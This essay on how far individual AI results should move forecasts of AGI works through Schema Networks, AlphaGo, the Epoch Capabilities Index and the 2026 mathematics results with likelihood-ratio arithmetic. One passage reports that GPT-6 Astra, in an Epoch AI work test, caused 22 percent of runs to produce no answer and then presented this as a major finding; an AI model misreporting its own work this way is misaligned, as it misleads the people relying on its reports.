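These questions are more useful for judging a claim than for predicting a method's future. The sentiment neuron and the Relation Network both did badly outside their original tests, but the ideas behind them, predicting text and comparing every pair of inputs, turned out to be important. A method's future also depends on how well it uses more data and better hardware, which a first paper may not cover.

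A reader who requires a result to pass every test will reject most early signs of progress. If an important result has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the seven tests, and the chances are independent, it will pass them all only 21 percent of the time. The real chances are neither equal nor independent, but any rule this strict will miss many important results. It would also count missing information as failure. OpenAI's silence about its Dota algorithm was a reason for uncertainty, and the algorithm later proved good enough to beat the world champions.

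Altered tests can be unfair to AI as well. Bowman points out that if a program makes any mistakes, somebody can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. That score doesn't measure how often the program fails in normal use. Jia and Liang's harsher test has a mild form of this problem, because they chose from several sentences the one that hurt each program most.

Published weaknesses also go out of date. Bowman looked at ten analyses of language models published at a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. He also found researchers citing Jia and Liang's results as if they described current systems. Someone who reads about the successes of the newest models and the failures of older ones will easily conclude that the successes are hollow.

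### A worked example: Schema Networks

Kansky and colleagues described learning causes and generalising from limited data as "essential abilities on the path toward generally intelligent systems". Their experiment is a good example to judge by the list of questions, because it does very well on one and less well on several others.

They measured points in versions of a single game and tested no human players. Their program also had a lot of help. It was given a list of objects, split into labelled parts, so it didn't have to interpret the screen, and the game was simple and completely predictable.

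The group checked whether this list explained the advantage. Giving A3C similar data raised its score with the higher paddle from 0.6 to 11.1, still far below the Schema Network's 41.4. They didn't test a version that learned the rules but planned in some other way, so the advantage could come from the rules, the planning or both. The Schema Network trained on half as many frames as A3C, so more practice doesn't explain its higher score, but the comparison leaves out computing time.

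The program was very good at coping with small changes, and it handled all four altered games in the table without retraining. But all four were forms of Breakout in which objects moved in the same way. The researchers retrained it for a further test in which bricks of some colours took away points. Later tests by Blüml and colleagues gave some independent support for using objects. The programs that lost least from the changes, about 20 percent, also worked from lists of objects instead of raw images.

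In June 2017, a careful reader could have concluded that learning a game's rules and planning with them was a promising way to handle altered versions of the game, at least when someone else identifies the objects for the system. The experiment gave little reason to expect general intelligence soon. Nine years later, Zeng and colleagues used a similar strategy on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness also called Schema, a name they took from Immanuel Kant. A language model identified the objects and wrote the rules.

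## How far one result should move a forecast

After working out what a result shows, a reader still has to decide how much it should change their forecast of AGI. Suppose someone in the summer of 2017 put the chance of AGI within ten years at 10 percent, then watched OpenAI's bot beat Dendi. They might have moved to 11 percent, 14 percent or 40 percent, and most forum comments gave no way of choosing between these. Probability theory provides a way if the reader can estimate two numbers.

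### The likelihood ratio

ratio = P(result, if AGI is near) / P(result, if AGI is not near)

new odds = old odds × ratio

A 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9. If the bot's win was 1.5 times as probable in a world where AGI is near as in one where it isn't, the odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent (1.5/10.5). If the win was 5 times as probable, the odds become 5 to 9, or about 36 percent.

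Counting gives the same answer. Suppose AGI is near in 10 of 100 possible worlds. The bot wins in 6 of those 10 and in 36 of the other 90. A reader who learns that the bot won must be in one of these 42 worlds. AGI is near in 6 of them, or about 14 percent.

| Chance before the result | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 9.2% |
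| 10% | 14% | 36% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% | 91% |

Two people can agree completely about a result and still disagree about how likely AGI is, if one started at 1 percent and the other at 50 percent.

### Estimating the ratio

It is best to start by estimating how probable the result was if AGI is still far away, a step enthusiasts tend to skip. Companies would still buy faster computers in that case, and researchers would still train programs on popular games. Programs had beaten the champions of checkers and chess in the 1990s, and AGI did not follow within ten years. So a win in a restricted Dota duel was fairly likely even if AGI is far away, perhaps 40 percent. If we put it at 60 percent when AGI is near, the ratio of the second probability to the first is 1.5.

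A result can be strong evidence that AGI is near only if it would have been improbable otherwise. Suppose a result had a 40 percent chance of happening even if AGI wasn't near. Its chance of happening if AGI was near can't be more than 100 percent, so the ratio of the two can't exceed 2.5, and the result can raise a 10 percent forecast to at most about 22 percent.

A reader who raises their estimate after a success should also lower it after a failure. If the bot had failed, the ratio would have been 40/60, and the estimate would have dropped from 10 percent to 7. Someone who counts only the successes will end up expecting AGI soon whatever happens. The LessWrong commenter of 2016 couldn't say how the world would look different if no singularity were approaching, and so had, in effect, no reason to think the ratio was anything but 1.

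These probabilities are guesses, and people can easily adjust them to get the answer they want. Writing them down beforehand helps, because a success tends to look either inevitable or decisive once it has happened.

### Several results and unseen failures

The ratios for several results can be multiplied only if each result would be just as informative to someone who already knew about the others. Five results that meet this condition, with a ratio of 1.5 each, have a combined ratio of 7.6, which raises a forecast from 10 percent to 46 percent. Results that come from one method don't meet it.

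AlphaZero's success at chess, for example, might have had a ratio of 1.5 before October 2017. But once AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go, the same method was likely to work on chess whether or not AGI was near. If we put the chance of success at 90 percent if AGI was near and 80 percent if it wasn't, the ratio for chess is only about 1.1. The two results together then take a reader from 10 percent to 16. Using 1.5 for both would take them to 20. The five DeepMind papers on the LessWrong commenter's list were also not independent evidence, since they shared a laboratory and an underlying technique.

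Unreported failures also weaken the evidence. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 independent projects, each with a 15 percent chance of success if AGI is near and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. A success on a project the reader picked in advance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the laboratory announces only that something worked, the reader learns much less, because the chance of at least one success is 96 percent if AGI is near and 88 percent if it isn't. That ratio is 1.09, which raises a 10 percent forecast that AGI is near to about 11 percent.

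### Brundage on AlphaGo

A forecast already includes some expected progress, so a result should change it only to the extent that the result differs from what the forecaster expected. Someone who expects the best Atari score to double this year learns little when it does.

*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) applied this idea to AlphaGo. Brundage published it on 8 March 2016, the day before the match with Lee Sedol. At that point, AlphaGo's only formal victory over a professional was 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion. Press reports presented that win as a sudden leap. Brundage compared it with other Go programs and with what DeepMind had spent.

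Other Go programs were already improving quickly. One or two researchers at Facebook had improved their program by two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached an even higher rank that January. Both programs used neural networks. DeepMind's chart compared AlphaGo with older programs, which made its lead look somewhat larger.

DeepMind had also used far more hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more than any previously reported Go program. The smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than the older programs. Extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from an Elo rating of about 2,200, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, including Go programming experts, and a large collection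 of human games.

Not everyone had expected the win to take another decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had predicted that in *Wired*, but Michael Bowling, a specialist in computer poker, had told Brundage a year earlier that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had simply extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year.

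Brundage concluded that readers should be at least slightly less impressed, but still considered AlphaGo a real achievement. His own forecast was also good. He applied the relationship DeepMind had found between hardware and playing strength to the longer thinking time of the coming match, and estimated AlphaGo's rating at around 3,500, about Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo won four of the five games.

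Brundage also wrote that success from self-play alone, or superhuman play at other games, would raise his opinion of the method. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero achieved both within 21 months, so by a standard he had set in advance, they were a reason to think more highly of it. But he had called this work progress towards "general approaches for building narrow systems", and said that general approaches for building general systems had yet to have their AlphaGo moment.

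Adjusting for resources shows how much the ideas improved, but a forecaster who wants to know what AI will do next year should include next year's spending in the trend. Brundage argued in *Modeling progress in AI* (2015) for modelling hardware, algorithms and human effort together, which would answer both questions. The choice of trend line also matters, because a score far above a straight line can fall exactly on an exponential curve. When Brundage extended the Atari scores in April 2016, he drew one of each and noted that a serious attempt would include error bars.

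### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so readers today don't have to draw the trend line themselves. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

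At the usual rate of 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress. GPT-6 Astra had been out for roughly two months, in which the trend would have added two or three points. The result was therefore only two or three points above the trend, or about two months' progress. Someone who already expected that rate had reason to bring their AGI date forward slightly, but not to redo their forecast from scratch.

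Even this surprise is close to the size of the corrections that Epoch AI makes to its own scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, and by November GPT-6 Astra was at 169. Such changes matter less if they move all the models together, as these nearly did. GPT-6.2 Astra also came out about a week after Fable 5.2 and matched its score (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*), which made a fluke less likely. But the two companies use similar methods and chips, so the second result adds less evidence than an independent one would.

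### What the index leaves out

A single overall score hides differences between fields. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone interested in when AI will replace programmers would have picked the wrong model as the leader if they had relied on the overall score.

The index also inherits the faults of benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI had just reviewed eight of them. It verified one, judged three flawed, and could not find enough information to grade the other four.

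The largest omission from AI milestones is ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output as they would an employee's. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

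The failures would be hard to find with an ordinary benchmark. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22 percent of the runs produced none. It then presented this as a major finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still crammed far too much into one chart. Hong and colleagues found the models better at well-defined tasks like coding than at tasks requiring judgement. They also point out that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade.

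In November, Hong (2026) tested the two models that now lead the index, and neither met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The test covered about a dozen tasks at one organisation, and the choice of tasks makes AI look a little worse than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that AI masters, the average will understate how much work AI has taken over.

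### The mathematics results of 2026

No result from 2017 compares with what happened in mathematics this year. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI was solving problems meant for top experts and a few of the open problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds. Epoch AI found the Erdős results hard to interpret because nobody knew how seriously people had tried to solve those problems. That worry was sensible, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) called the Erdős problems the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes and was still asking in August what set them apart from the rest of mathematics.

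On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63 percent of the problems and solve special cases of another 27 percent. One paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges, and OpenAI's model ruled them out in a quarter of the strip. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis itself.

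djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wave against the historical trend. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most, 32 fell in six months. The previous record was four in a whole year, so the rate was about 16 times the old maximum. Mathematicians did not see it coming either. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that had nothing to do with each other. The people who wrote in had chosen to do so, but djbinder's count doesn't depend on their reactions.

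| | The cases of 2017 | Mathematics in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successes | A few games or benchmarks | 372 problems in one release |
| Breadth | Usually one trained network for each task | One model across most areas of mathematics |
| Origin of the tasks | Games and tests on which people or programs already did well | Questions that mathematicians had posed and failed to answer |
| Checking | Scores and matches that the laboratories arranged | Complete machine-checked proofs for 42% of the problems |

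The third row matters most. An open problem rules out the memorised answers and accidental shortcuts that can spoil a prepared test, and a proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on how fluent or confident a proof sounds. The breadth of the results addresses the suspicion that the models had only one trick. Only 21 percent of the problems in OpenAI's release were resolved by a counterexample, so most of the work was general argument rather than a search for one exception.

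The proofs also remain significant after Brundage's adjustment for effort. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that one agent with one prompt produced nearly every result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000, though the paper on the zeta function used a different procedure and probably much more computing. AlphaGo, by contrast, took a team of specialists to build and played only Go.

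We can also count the failures, which was rarely possible in 2017. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 9 percent and fully solved about 6 percent. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. A mathematician who picks an open problem should therefore still expect the model to fail. But the low success rate hardly weakens the evidence about what AI can do, since a few years earlier most people would have expected it to solve none of the 4,000.

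### What the proofs imply about other work

How much this should move an AGI forecast again depends on the bottom of the fraction, which is the chance of seeing such a wave by now if AGI was not near. Suppose a reader put the chance that AGI was near at 10 percent before the wave, and thinks the wave had a 30 percent chance of happening by now if AGI was near. If the reader gives it a 3 percent chance otherwise, the ratio is 10 and the estimate rises to 53 percent. A sceptic who starts with the same estimates, but thinks AI could easily have become good at mathematics early, might put that last chance at 15 percent. The ratio is then 2, and the estimate rises to 18 percent.

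Forecasts made before the event support the lower figure. Researchers in the 2016 survey typically gave a 5 percent chance to either of the two hard mathematical tasks, so the sceptic can't just claim afterwards that mathematics was always going to be easy.

But there is a good argument for the higher figure that people could have made in 2017. As in Go, a computer can check every attempt at a mathematics problem, which is a great advantage for training. Problem statements are also short and complete, the requirements don't change partway through, and failed attempts hurt nobody. Most jobs lack these advantages, and in Epoch AI's tests the models did worst on tasks that depended on judgement and had no clear answer. People had also chosen almost all of the problems.

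A ratio between these two seems right, and well above anything the results of 2017 could justify. General-purpose models can do more than mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the underlying model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped engineers with software migrations that had been infeasible. Anthropic chose these examples and doesn't list the model's failures, so they are better evidence of its range than of its reliability.

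Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no immediate practical use for the proofs. He thinks that people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics eventually changes science and technology, and he is probably right. Still, the delay means we can't yet use economic effects to check how general the models' abilities are.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

All of these calculations assume that "AGI is near" is either true or false. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025). They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They don't expect either to be true of AGI. They think no particular level of capability has special significance, and that a company's announcement of AGI would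 give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

Their argument about definitions is the strongest part. Definitions of AGI refer to its effects, its inner workings or its behaviour:

- **Effects:** OpenAI's definition of 2018 requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. This depends on the world as much as on the system. An AI can't replace a medical researcher, for instance, if the law forbids it to run trials on patients.
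- **Inner workings:** Whether a system "really" understands or plans is very hard to observe.
- **Behaviour:** Benchmarks are observable, but developers can optimise for them without making anything more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described "powerful AI" partly by what it could do, including proving unsolved theorems, and partly by what people would let it do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. AI has now proved such theorems, but the proofs alone gave it no control over anything. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic change to take decades, as it did with electricity, because firms must reorganise their work and train their staff. The gap between the index and Epoch AI's office tasks fits this view, but it fits equally well with the view that AI needs another year or two of improvement.

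The essay shows that an announcement of AGI would tell us little, but forecasting can still be useful if the forecaster replaces the vague hypothesis with an observable one, such as that an AI will meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on every task by the end of 2028. The ratio then has a definite meaning. Without an observable hypothesis, people can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, and defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and, as he admits, most actual jobs. Under the definition in Grace's survey, which covers every task, the same model isn't close.

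### Acting before the evidence is decisive

In his essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky gives the opposite warning, that people who wait for an unmistakable result will wait too long. Mowshowitz argues that if trends continue, we might within a year have AI capable of all remote work, or of overthrowing governments, but he adds, "We also might not." Aaronson wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies now to pace their progress and work out how to keep AI under control.

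A reader can support taking precautions without being convinced that AGI is near. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if AGI came soon, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that is above 5 percent. A reader who puts the chance at 10 percent should already take it, and a result that raises their estimate to 14 percent doesn't change the decision. If the precaution costs 6 units, the threshold is 30 percent, and only a result with a likelihood ratio of about 4 or more would persuade the same reader to take it.

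Waiting for a decisive result also has risks. If a law takes two years to write and pass, and the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, legislators will be regulating systems that score 28 points higher than the one that convinced them. In mathematics, AI went from a few scattered Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis in less than a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that treating AGI as a bomb to be raced for or contained leads to harmful policies, such as a Manhattan Project for AI, and that governments should concentrate on helping people use AI safely. But they concede they could be wrong about AI rapidly improving itself, and they want early-warning systems for it. Those systems would have to give a warning before anyone could be sure.
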